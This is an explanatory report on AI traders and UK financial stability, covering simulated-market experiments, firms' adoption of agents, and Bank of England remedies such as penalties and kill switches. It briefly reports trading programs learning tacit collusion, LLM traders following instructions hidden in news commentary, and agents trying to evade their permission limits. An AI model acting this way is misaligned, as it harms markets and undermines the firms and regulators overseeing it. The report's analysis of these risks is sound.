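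In the first version of the experiment, herding is never profitable because the price already reflects everything that earlier trades reveal. After one purchase, for example, the price is 70. A trader with a good hint should then value the asset at about 84 and buy it, while a trader with a bad hint should value it at 50 and sell. In the second version, the market maker assumes there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value, so the price moves too slowly. After several purchases, the price can be so low relative to the asset's value that even a trader with a bad hint would profit from following the earlier buyers.

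Hansen and Lee tested four LLMs (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro) and averaged the results. The table compares these averages with the results for the professionals of 2009. The figures for trades with and against the crowd come from an update that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June under the same title.

| Share of decisions | Professionals, first version | LLMs, first version | Professionals, second version | LLMs, second version |
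|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private hint | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| – with the crowd (herding) | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| – against the crowd | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The LLMs never herded in these tests. But the professionals herded in only 5% or 6% of decisions, so AI could reduce herding only slightly.

The LLMs' reasons are also less reassuring than the result. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their own hint alone, at 70 after a good one and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody else had traded. In one round of the second version, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price stood at 62. The asset was worth 83 on average even to a trader with a bad hint. Claude 3.7 mistakenly valued it at 30 and sold, which kept it from following the other traders but cost it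 money.

A firm would try to correct such a mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the LLMs in which rounds herding was profitable, the LLMs herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Nobody can give a real trader such exact advice, but a firm that tunes an LLM for profit would also be pushing it to herd when herding is profitable.

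Another test showed how copies of an LLM can all make the same mistake. The hints were originally white for good and blue for bad, and the results hardly changed when Hansen and Lee switched to green for good and red for bad. But when they made red good and green bad, the share of decisions that followed the hint fell from 99% to 51% in the second version. Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, even though the instructions explained the colours, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 coped well. The equivalent in a real market might be news that is usually good but this time is bad, such as a fall in interest rates that signals a coming recession.

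Hansen and Lee define herding more narrowly than the Bank does, and their experiment leaves out the cause that most worries the Bank, which is traders reacting in the same way to the same information. They gave each trader a separate hint, so LLMs that relied on their hints often traded in different directions. If all the LLMs had read the same headline and relied on it, nearly all of them would have been on the same side of the market. Hansen and Lee acknowledge this risk but did not set out to study it.

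Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how rational LLM traders are. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLMs played a market game that tends to produce bubbles and crashes when people play it, but prices mostly stayed near the asset's true value. The LLMs also ended with more similar portfolios than people do, which suggests less variety in their strategies. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports pronounced human-like habits in LLM traders, which its authors suspect come from the human writing in the training data. They also found that LLMs' trades matched their stated expectations more closely than human investors' trades do. If so, LLMs that make the same forecast may act on it more uniformly than people would.

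### A run on a sound fund

Reinforcement learning did much worse than LLMs in a simulated investment fund in *Ex Machina*, a paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. Both kinds of AI had the same choice between cashing in their shares and staying invested. One of the four authors works at the Bundesbank, a partner in the Logos project, but the research began before the project launched.

The fund has 50 investors, each with a share worth 1. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 decide separately whether to leave. Because the fund sells in a hurry, it has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. The remaining assets then grow by an amount that depends on the strength of the fund's investments, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

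At a strength of 0.7, each share grows to 1.40 if nobody leaves. But if 29 investors leave, the fund has to sell 36.25 of its 50 to pay them. The remaining 13.75 grows to 19.25, or about 0.92 for each of the 21 who stayed. An investor who expects the others to leave should therefore leave too, so the fear of a run can cause one. At a strength of 0.8, each investor who stayed would still get 1.05. Above about 0.77, staying is the better choice whatever the others do.

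The reinforcement-learning investors used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of what each choice is worth. After each attempt, the new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. The investors trained for 500,000 rounds and made random choices less often as training went on. The LLM investors were 30 separate calls to one model, DeepSeek's R1. In each call, the model received a description of the fund and made a decision without practice.

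At first the fund's return was certain. The Q-learning investors all left when the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The LLMs also acted alike when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, but in between, some left and others stayed.

Anand and colleagues then made the return risky without changing its average. At a strength of 0.8, the fund had an 80% chance of doubling what was left and a 20% chance of paying nothing. An investor who cares only about the average should ignore the change, as the LLMs did. The Q-learning investors, however, now withdrew even from funds where staying would have paid more on average whatever the others did.

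The cause is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt on a hot stove lid will also avoid a cold one. Suppose an investor correctly values staying at 1.6 when the strength is 0.8. A default pays nothing, so the estimate drops to 1.44. After five defaults in a row, it is 0.94, which is less than the guaranteed 1 from leaving. Such a streak starts about once in 3,000 attempts, but the training includes roughly 20,000 rounds at each level of strength.

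From then on, the investor leaves and receives 1 in every round unless it stays at random, which is the only way it gets new information about staying. By the end of training, it chooses at random in fewer than 1% of rounds. Each departure also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which lowers the other investors' estimates of the value of staying.

Further tests support this explanation. At a strength of 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and later drifted back towards leaving, and they drifted sooner if they gave more weight to recent payoffs. When losses were smaller, with a default still paying 0.75, the investors stopped running from funds that were safe to stay in, at least within the training period. Allowing the fund to run out of cash, so that some of those who left got nothing, made the runs worse.

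The result depends heavily on investors experimenting less over time. Anand and colleagues accept that constant experimenting would bring the estimates closer to the true averages, but they consider it unrealistic because training is costly. That reasoning is debatable for a trading firm, which can let a program experiment cheaply in a simulated market before it handles any money. A firm could also notice that its program was avoiding profitable investments. The study is good evidence that a badly trained system can start a needless run, but weaker evidence that the systems firms use would.

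The LLMs failed in a different way. All 30 received the same prompt, and the researchers used the setting that minimises randomness, yet at a strength of 0.55 their written reasoning diverged. Some assumed that the rest would stay because staying benefited everyone, while others assumed equal odds or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences in the computation were enough to change an LLM's decision. A supervisor who tested one copy would therefore learn little about how another would behave.

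The LLMs became more predictable when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. All of them reasoned that investors would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, the standard answer in economic theory. Some identified the problem as a "global game", the economists' term for it. The LLMs seem to know the theory, but a real panic would not resemble a textbook problem so closely.

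In slides on the same research, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) asked, but did not answer, whether a kill switch for AI agents could prevent panics. In the paper, Anand and colleagues argued more firmly that regulators need to know the types of AI that firms use, because a stress test that treated all AI investors alike would miss the difference between the two types.

### Errors that do not cancel out

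*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines whether LLMs from different companies make similar trades. It divides each trade into two parts. The first part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its value. For example, if an asset costs 100 but is worth 120 based on the available information, a trader has a reason to buy, and buying for that reason helps to correct the price. The second part reflects everything else, such as recent price trends and analysts' opinions.

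One trader's excess buying tends to offset another's excess selling if the remainders are unrelated, but related remainders push the price in the same direction. To calculate how much difference this makes, let N be the number of traders, σ² the variance of each one's remainder (a measure of how widely it varies), and ρ the average correlation between two traders' remainders, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical movements.

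The average remainder is the sum of all the remainders divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N². The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each of the N traders. It also contains ρσ² once for each trader paired with each of the others, which makes N(N − 1) times. Therefore:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second, ρσ², does not depend on N, so the total cannot fall below ρσ² however many traders there are. Investors see the same effect in share portfolios, where owning more companies reduces the risk from any one of them but not the risk that the whole market falls.

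Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With eight LLMs, the variance is 0.011/8 + 0.010, or about 0.0114, compared with 0.021/8, or about 0.0026, if the LLMs were independent.

| Number of LLM traders | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
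| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Increasing the number of traders from eight to 100 would remove 92% of the remaining variance if the traders were independent, but only 11% with the correlation Ross and colleagues measured.

The estimates come from seven LLMs that each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied in price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of LLMs. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability had more similar remainders. Ability and a shared supplier together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. Ability accounted for almost all of this, and having the same supplier made no significant difference.

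If this holds more widely, it undermines the common remedy of limiting how much the system depends on any single model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) recommended that remedy in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a mathematical study that also found a floor that more agents cannot remove. But firms that chose the best models from several suppliers might still end up with traders that make similar decisions. Ross and colleagues therefore want regulators to test groups of models for correlation as well as checking each model separately.

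The evidence on suppliers is limited, however. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. The test also compares only different models, so it cannot show what happens when many firms use the same one, which was Breeden's concern in Hong Kong.

The link with ability is stronger but also uncertain. Seven LLMs are a small sample, and the 21 pairs are not independent because each LLM appears in six of them. Weak LLMs may have had less similar remainders simply because their answers were more erratic. A shared remainder can also include sensible reactions to the same trend or the same analyst, so it is not always an error.

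### Sound and misleading information

The harm similar trades do, if any, depends largely on whether the traders are right about the asset's value. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. LLM traders, which received a roughly accurate estimate of the value, replaced some or all of a group of traders who bought and sold at random.

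The more LLMs took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. This was true of all three LLMs tested, each in a separate market. When every trader was an LLM, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that scored higher on a general knowledge and reasoning test had larger gaps. Gemini, which scored lowest, kept the price closest to the true value because it placed the largest orders for a given gap.

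The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to every trader's prompt in each round. When the commentary mixed ordinary good and bad news, the LLMs still kept the price near the true value. In another set of runs, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When the true value jumped to 120, traders who believed the commentary would have valued the asset below 100 and sold when they should have bought.

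When the commentary was misleading, adding more LLM traders pushed prices further from the true value, because they all read the same text and so placed more orders in the wrong direction. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With the mixed commentary, every order had moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders and 54% of Haiku's did. The figure for Sonnet, the most capable of the three, was 42%, which is lower than the 50% expected by chance.

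The result shows that a trader can seem to trade very well when its information is sound, yet help drive the price away from its true value when the information is bad. However, this is a harsh test, because the false commentary continued for all 100 rounds and no source contradicted it. The commentary claimed that the estimate was wrong and also included an instruction to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether LLMs obey instructions hidden in their news. The result does not show that LLMs are easier to mislead than people, because there was no human comparison, and people who read eight unanimous warnings in every round might have sold too.

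Prices can also stray from an asset's true value without false news. Lopez-Lira simulated a market of eight traders, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an asset worth $28. The price rose towards that value when it started at $14, but it was still far too high after 15 rounds when it started at $56. He concluded that the LLMs corrected low prices better than high ones. But he instructed two of the eight traders to be optimists and none to be pessimists, and he banned short selling, both of which tend to keep prices up whether or not the traders are AI.

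### Tacit collusion

In Hall's thought experiment, the trader called Flo might learn that cooperating with rivals paid better than competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in simulations of traders that use reinforcement learning. The traders learned to earn more than they could have by competing, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

Lopez-Lira describes two ways this happened. The first was through price-trigger strategies, in which each trader typically trades gently until a price move suggests that a rival has stopped doing so, then trades aggressively to punish the rival. The second was through a self-confirming bias in learning. A trader that has lost money on a bold trade may avoid bold trades from then on, and so never find out that they are usually profitable. If every trader learns the same caution, they all compete less and share higher profits.

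The second route resembles the hot stove effect but has different consequences. As Anand and colleagues point out, collusion benefits the traders who take part, whereas the run on the fund hurt all of them. A firm therefore has little reason to fix a program that has learned to collude, though it has a reason to fix one that causes needless runs. Collusion can also occur without causing a crash. Collusion matters most to the FCA, which would have to prove misconduct by firms whose programs had exchanged no messages.

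### Why the results differ

How the AI makes decisions is part of the explanation. In the simulated fund, both kinds of investor faced the same payoffs, but the Q-learning investors reacted to their own past losses, while the LLMs worked out an average from the prompt. Future AI traders may do both. An LLM that recorded its losses and learned from them might behave somewhat more like the Q-learning investors, and Anand and colleagues suggest this as a subject for further research.

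Shared information also affects whether traders herd, but the effect depends on the task. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, LLMs that read identical commentary made similar decisions. They had to judge what an asset was worth, and the commentary contained an answer. LLMs given identical prompts in the fund made different decisions. The right choice there depended on what the other investors would do, and the prompt contained no information about that.

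Private information had opposite effects for the same reason. Hansen and Lee's traders made different choices when given separate hints, because each LLM treated its own hint as the answer. In the fund, the LLMs could all use their separate estimates to predict one another in the same way.

A real crisis involves both kinds of judgement. In September 2022, a gilt trader had to judge what the government's plans meant for the value of gilts and how many more gilts the LDI funds would have to sell. An experiment that tests only one could make LLM traders look either too uniform or too unpredictable.

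None of these experiments shows whether LLMs pay more attention to one another when markets are under stress. This matters because, as Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically, if agents defer to one another more in bad times, their behaviour becomes correlated even without shared bad news. The numbers in their study are only illustrative.

### How far the results carry to real markets

The FPC worries about rare events, which small experiments are likely to miss. Ross and colleagues ran each set-up in their simulated market three or five times, and Anand and colleagues ran their LLM investors three times. If a market crashed in one run out of 50, five runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no crash. Q-learning experiments are easier to repeat, and Anand and colleagues trained their Q-learning investors 25 times, but these investors are much simpler than a modern trading system.

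Most of the simulated markets contain a single asset, so trouble cannot spread between markets the way it does when a fund sells gilts to cover losses on AI shares.

It is also hard to create a realistic variety of traders by giving LLMs different personalities. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 32 simulated investors trade five American shares through 2024. Every ten trading days, the investors could switch between following price trends and studying companies' accounts. Half had instructions that gave them a tendency to herd, which should have made them more likely to switch to the more popular style.

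That instruction made no significant difference with three of the four LLMs tested. Telling them to be averse to losses worked with all four, and telling them to respond to mispriced shares worked with none. More surprisingly, in the first version of Hansen and Lee's experiment, LLMs told to act like people swayed by greed and fear followed their private hints in 90% of decisions, while LLMs told to act as automated advisers did so in 54%.

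Lopez-Lira's traders, by contrast, stuck to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. It may be easier for an LLM to do a job, such as offering to buy and sell, than to act out a temperament. A researcher who fills a market with "cautious" and "greedy" LLMs should therefore check that they behave differently before drawing conclusions about variety.

The published simulations may understate the danger because they leave out the effects of borrowing, their most important omission for financial stability. The investors that Li and colleagues simulated could not borrow, and the traders in the other LLM markets did not face demands for cash from lenders. If LLM traders had borrowed heavily, a modest error they shared could set off forced sales like those in the gilt crisis, and even traders that recognised the error would have to sell.

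Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The simulations have no circuit breakers, no risk managers who can overrule a trader, and few or no people looking for bargains after a fall. Any of these might have stopped the LLMs in the misleading-commentary test from pushing the price so far from its true value.

The LLMs tested are also out of date. Hansen and Lee's main results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and even the newest models that Ross and colleagues tested are weaker than the best available by late 2026. Newer models may be better at avoiding simple mistakes, as Claude 3.7 was when the colours changed. But the LLMs in Hansen and Lee's experiment avoided herding largely because they failed to learn from other traders' decisions. A better model might correctly conclude that the other traders know something, and buy or sell along with them.

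## Use of AI agents in markets during 2026 and the limits the Bank is considering

At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the FPC reviewed the four channels in its 2025 paper, considering how large each risk was, how it was changing and whether the Bank had the data to track it. The simulated markets are full of AI traders, but the committee found little evidence that real firms used advanced AI for their core trading and investment or for decisions on loans and insurance, according to the Bank of England's record of the meeting, published in April. "Advanced" here means complex deep learning, generative AI and agents, so the finding does not cover the simpler algorithms that firms have used to trade for decades.

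Firms judged that the risks of using such unpredictable AI in their most important work exceeded the gains. The FPC did not expect this to last. More firms intended to expand their use of advanced AI, and the committee thought adoption could accelerate sharply once better technology changed that judgment.

### What firms told the regulators

The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the mix of firms and the questions had changed. Most of the detail comes from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

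Business Quarter reported that about 80% of those firms used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy". Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The figures overlap because one firm can have several kinds of agent. The FPC also gave a figure of 2% for fully autonomous AI in 2025, but that was a share of AI uses, not of firms, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

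Trading was among the tasks firms were least willing to hand over to AI agents. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders call agentic trading "a long way off", partly because an agent might go rogue and partly because their work depends on human relationships.

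This evidence is consistent, but firms reported it themselves. The survey also gives a small firm and a giant bank equal weight, although the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated highly important. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which firms they are and what the agents do.

Human approval is also better protection against a rogue trade than against herding. Suppose agents at 20 funds read the same headline and all recommend selling the same bond. The managers would slow the selling, and some would refuse to sell, but if they usually take the advice, most of the sales would still go through. Every one of those agents would count as decision support in the survey. Using the same models could therefore make firms act alike well before any firm lets an agent trade alone.

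### Two trials in November

On 17 November two pairs of companies announced that their AI agents had dealt with each other.

In a trial by the American bank BNY and Microsoft, two AI agents negotiated a trade in US Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt. Microsoft's treasury department told its agent which terms were acceptable. The agents then negotiated the price through a system that limited what they could do and whom they could deal with, and checked that both sides understood the terms the same way. People approved the result, according to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*. BNY stressed in a press release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the arrangement worked "while preserving human authority".

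In a simulation, JPMorgan and the South Korean company Hyundai Card went further in one respect by not requiring a person to approve ordinary transactions. Singh's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* describes two hypothetical subsidiaries, one of which had to keep its account above a minimum balance. When the balance fell too low, the other subsidiary's agent compared exchange rates from several banks and instructed JPMorgan's agent to convert and send the money. JPMorgan's agent checked the requester's identity and authority.

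| | BNY and Microsoft | JPMorgan and Hyundai Card |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | A US Treasury bill trade | Currency conversions and transfers |
| Real money | Yes | No |
| Human approval | People approved the agreed trade | Not needed within preset limits; other requests went to a person or were rejected |
| Next step | More tests, including loans against securities (repo) and foreign-exchange payments | Several agents negotiating with one another, in the first half of 2027 |

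Neither trial let an agent spend real money without a person's approval, and both left the agents little room for judgement about markets. Microsoft had set the acceptable terms, and a minimum balance determined when Hyundai Card's agent acted. The trials show that two agents can complete a deal, but they do not show how hundreds of agents would respond to a crash.

BNY's plans for repo bear more directly on financial stability, because many firms turn to repo for cash in a crisis. An agent negotiating such a loan might settle on worse terms within seconds, or withdraw, where a human dealer would have phoned an old client. But demand for these agents is still modest. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* cites a survey in which 47% of chief financial officers would give AI agents no access to treasury management, and 32% were highly interested. A JPMorgan executive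 told CNBC that accountability and the risk of letting agents act without direct oversight were bigger hurdles than technology.

### Private gain and public cost

Firms' caution has so far kept agents out of core trading, but the FPC has a reason not to rely on it. In March the committee argued that a firm deciding whether to use an agent may not consider the harm to others, such as more payments fraud or a market more prone to sharp movements.

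As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent would earn a fund an extra £2 million a year by reacting faster to news, but would also raise the yearly chance of a gilt market crash by 0.1 percentage points. If a crash would cost the country £5 billion, the agent adds £5 million a year to the expected cost of crashes. A fund that would suffer 1% of the damage bears only £50,000 of that, so it gains by using the agent even though the country as a whole loses £3 million a year on average.

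Better technology could make this problem worse. Firms hold back because an unpredictable agent might lose them money. A more reliable agent would remove that fear, but it may be just as likely to sell when everyone else's agents sell. Firms would then have good reason to adopt agents even though the danger to the market had not fallen. Hall's imaginary trader Val is an example of this, because it causes trouble by succeeding.

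According to Business Quarter, the FPC still judged in November that firms made limited use of agents in functions important to the whole financial system. It wanted stronger safeguards as firms gave agents more authority and independence. It also applied the argument to agents used by customers. For example, if savers let agents move their money to whichever account pays most, deposits could leave a bank faster than the bank or its regulators can respond, even if every agent does what its owner wants.

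### Breeden's change of emphasis

In 2024 Breeden saw no need yet to change the Bank's technology-agnostic rules, and in her letter of April 2026 she still presented their flexibility as a strength. Her emphasis had changed by 30 June, when she told a central bankers' forum in Sintra, Portugal, that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said that relying on a person to oversee everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic, and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

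Her reasons had more to do with AI's capabilities than with its current use in trading. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But the length of software task that the best models could complete had been doubling about every four months in 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019, and that spring's cyber advances suggested an even faster pace. She said the Bank had been surprised once and should expect further surprises.

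Firms had already raised the doubt about human oversight at the Bank's own meetings in late 2025. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that agents were making the idea of a "human in the loop" harder to sustain. Several participants wanted to rely less on understanding a model's inner workings and more on testing it, monitoring it and limiting what it can do.

Press reports made the change sound larger than it was. The News' *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability*, drawing on Reuters, reported that Breeden had signalled a need for bespoke AI regulation for the first time. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported her as saying that regulation "must change". She in fact said that authorities must keep asking whether the existing frameworks are sufficient. This was still a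 real shift, since she had been defending those frameworks three months earlier, but she proposed no rule.

### The AI Consortium on contagion

Breeden's speech also drew on the AI Consortium, which she co-chairs with David Geale of the FCA. One of its four workshops studied how AI might speed up contagion, the spread of trouble from one firm or market to others.

By June the workshop had nearly finished its analysis. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month distinguish fast contagion from slow. An outage at a shared supplier could visibly disrupt many firms within minutes. A similar error in many firms' models might spread gradually, and each firm's results could look normal until somebody compared them. For example, if 30 lenders' models all slightly underestimate the same risk, no single lender has an obvious reason to investigate.

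The workshop concluded that effective tests might have to cover several firms at once, which gives more support to the Treasury Committee's case for testing than to the Bank's reply. Members also recommended wargaming, in which participants act out a crisis to find out what might fail, rather than forecasting a single outcome. They wanted supervisors to ask whether each firm can use AI systems safely and whether the financial system as a whole can "observe, test, and contain" what those systems do. Breeden asked the second question in almost the same words at Sintra, but left out "test".

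In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members doubted that AI-driven markets were so different from those with ordinary algorithms. Others answered that AI adds scale and can respond differently to the same input. Any remedy has to account for these varying responses, because a supervisor cannot assume that an agent that behaved well in a test will do so again. The members' views do not indicate Bank policy.

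### Public-policy goals in the objective function

At Sintra, Breeden listed possible remedies to explore in the simulation work. One, which she had also mentioned in April, is to write public-policy goals into agents' objective functions, perhaps as a penalty for harming the market.

Suppose a fund's agent expects the price of a bond to fall by 4% and is deciding how much to sell. Let q be the size of the sale in millions of pounds. Selling avoids a loss of 0.04q. But a larger sale pushes the price down further while the agent is still selling, which costs the fund, say, 0.0002q². The regulator adds a penalty equal to λ times that cost, to stand for the losses the sale imposes on others:

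Score = 0.04q − 0.0002q² − λ(0.0002q²)

The score is highest when one more pound of sales adds as much through the first term as it subtracts through the other two. This happens when 0.04 = 0.0004(1 + λ)q, so the best sale is q = 100/(1 + λ).

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Amount sold | Fund's gain, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 million | £2.0 million |
| 1 | £50 million | £1.5 million |
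| 3 | £25 million | £0.9 million |

The penalty can be applied only to the agent's score, which changes what the agent learns to do without anyone having to pay a fine. With λ at 1, the agent sells half as much and the fund gives up £0.5 million.

A firm might resist the penalty because of that £0.5 million, since a rival without the penalty could still sell the full £100 million. An asset manager would also have to explain to its clients why its agent had deliberately accepted a lower return. If the scheme were voluntary, the firms that joined would probably be the ones that needed it least.

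Breeden has not said who would set λ. The FPC could recommend that the FCA do so, but foreign funds also trade gilts, so a UK rule might need matching rules abroad. Whoever set λ would need to estimate how much a sale harms others, and simulations such as Project Logos might help with that.

The penalty is less effective against herding than against one large sale because it is based on each agent's own effect on the price. If ten small funds each sell £10 million, the market has to absorb the same £100 million as when one fund sells it all. But with λ at 1, the penalty on each small fund is only £20,000, so the total is £200,000, compared with £2 million for the single fund.

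A regulator could instead link the penalty to how much everyone is selling, and publish a measure of market stress for the agents to use. But if the penalty rose sharply once prices had fallen by 5%, agents would have a reason to sell at 4.9%. A constant penalty would avoid this rush to sell early, but it would also discourage useful sales on calm days, including those that bring down an inflated price.

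An LLM trader would need an instruction instead of a penalty, and in published simulations LLMs have often failed to adopt the temperament that researchers gave them. Agents may also try to get round restrictions. Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street called agents' attempts to evade the limits on their permissions a serious security problem, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*. Changing an agent's goals also does not help a fund whose lender is demanding cash.

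### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Breeden also suggested a market-wide guardrail that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It would resemble the circuit breakers and kill switches already in use, but would cover many firms and markets at once.

It could work in two ways, and Breeden did not choose between them. The authorities could halt all trading, which is simple but also stops people who have good reasons to trade, such as a pension fund that needs to sell gilts to raise cash by the afternoon. Gilts also mostly trade in direct deals between dealers and investors, so a halt would have to cover many firms and trading platforms rather than one exchange.

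Alternatively, the authorities could halt only the AI agents. They would then need to know which orders came from agents, perhaps through a register or a label on each order. People could still look for bargains, but the halt could remove many buyers along with the sellers.

A switch for "faulty" models would also be harder to trigger than a circuit breaker, which acts when the price has moved by a set amount. Somebody would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, that a model is at fault. In the case that most worries the FPC, there may be no faulty model, since each agent could be making a sensible sale for its owner. A price trigger is therefore better suited to herding, and in the Bank's own earlier simulations, circuit breakers made flash crashes rarer and smaller. However, traders who know where the trigger is may still hurry to sell before the price reaches it.

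Members of the AI Consortium raised two further objections in February. Agents may act too quickly for the usual chain of people to decide whether to stop a system, and a kill switch could itself cause harm. Some members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a system but also impedes payments across the financial system.

The JPMorgan and Hyundai Card trial shows how that could happen. Its agents converted currency and transferred it to an account that had to stay above a minimum balance. If such a system were in real use, a regulator that switched off the agents to calm the currency market would also stop the transfers. Companies that were expecting the money, but had nothing to do with the trouble in the currency market, might then miss their own payments.

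A narrower switch would reduce this risk. In June the Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate an LLM's reasoning from the ordinary software that carries out its decisions. A firm could place the switch at that boundary, so that the software blocks new trades but completes payments already due. The firm would also need a plan for anything the agent leaves unresolved, such as a half-finished sale or a loan that expires that evening. Firms could rehearse this, since it would be unwise to rely on a switch that nobody has tested in a crisis.

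*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, considered giving authorities powers, set up in advance, to cut agents off from financial services in high-risk situations. It suggested that a central bank might hold such powers where financial stability was at stake, and that consumer regulators might oversee a register of digital wallets controlled by agents. The attraction is that the authorities could restore access later if the fears proved exaggerated. But this would be a large power, since an agent that cannot pay or trade is of little use to its owner.

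### Who answers for an agent

The UK already holds named executives responsible for their part of a firm, whatever technology the firm uses. On 30 October, four regulators, including the FCA, applied the same principle to AI agents that act for members of the public. They said in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

This does not fully settle who is at fault when several organisations are involved. If one company's agent misreads an offer from another's, the fault could lie with either company, the supplier of the model or whoever wrote the instructions. BNY's system keeps a record of the agents' messages, the checks on them and the human decisions, which would help to settle such a dispute. Head Topics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität* reported that the FPC called in November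 for clarity about liability and accountability when fraud or errors occur.

The 2026 survey suggests that many executives would struggle to explain the AI they are responsible for. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Báo Mới reports that firms had the fewest controls on conduct towards customers and markets, which includes preventing price manipulation. Having few controls in this area is a weakness if trading agents can learn to collude.

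Stricter accountability would give managers a reason to test agents, limit them and keep good records. It would do less about herding, because after a crash each manager could show that the firm had understood its agent, that the agent had stayed within its limits and that selling had been reasonable. To hold managers responsible for the combined result, a regulator would have to require something more specific, such as taking part in tests with other firms or keeping enough cash to avoid a forced sale. The cash requirement would help whether people or agents were trading. Regulators have made LDI funds hold larger buffers since 2022, and in March the FPC noted that those funds had coped well with that month's turmoil.

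### Rules and consultations by December 2026

By early December none of the three remedies had become a rule for AI traders, and neither the Bank nor the FCA had opened a consultation on one. Their formal work on AI dealt mostly with other risks.

| Authority | Measure | Bearing on AI traders |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October | Firms should test their AI systems and have fallbacks, but each firm does so alone |
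| FCA | Extension of incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses | Could reveal faults that several firms share |
| FCA, with other regulators, industry and AI companies | A planned framework for "agentic finance" | Will cover agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution |
| Bank and PRA | A consultation on managing cyber and technology risk, confirmed in July | None directly |
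| Treasury | A planned consultation on payments made by AI agents | None directly |

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes the FCA's measures, and UK Finance (2026) describes the Bank and PRA consultation. Of these, the extension of incident reporting comes closest to a new obligation. It could help against slow contagion, because the FCA would see reports from many firms and might notice a common error that no firm could see alone. It would not warn of herding, which can happen without any failure.

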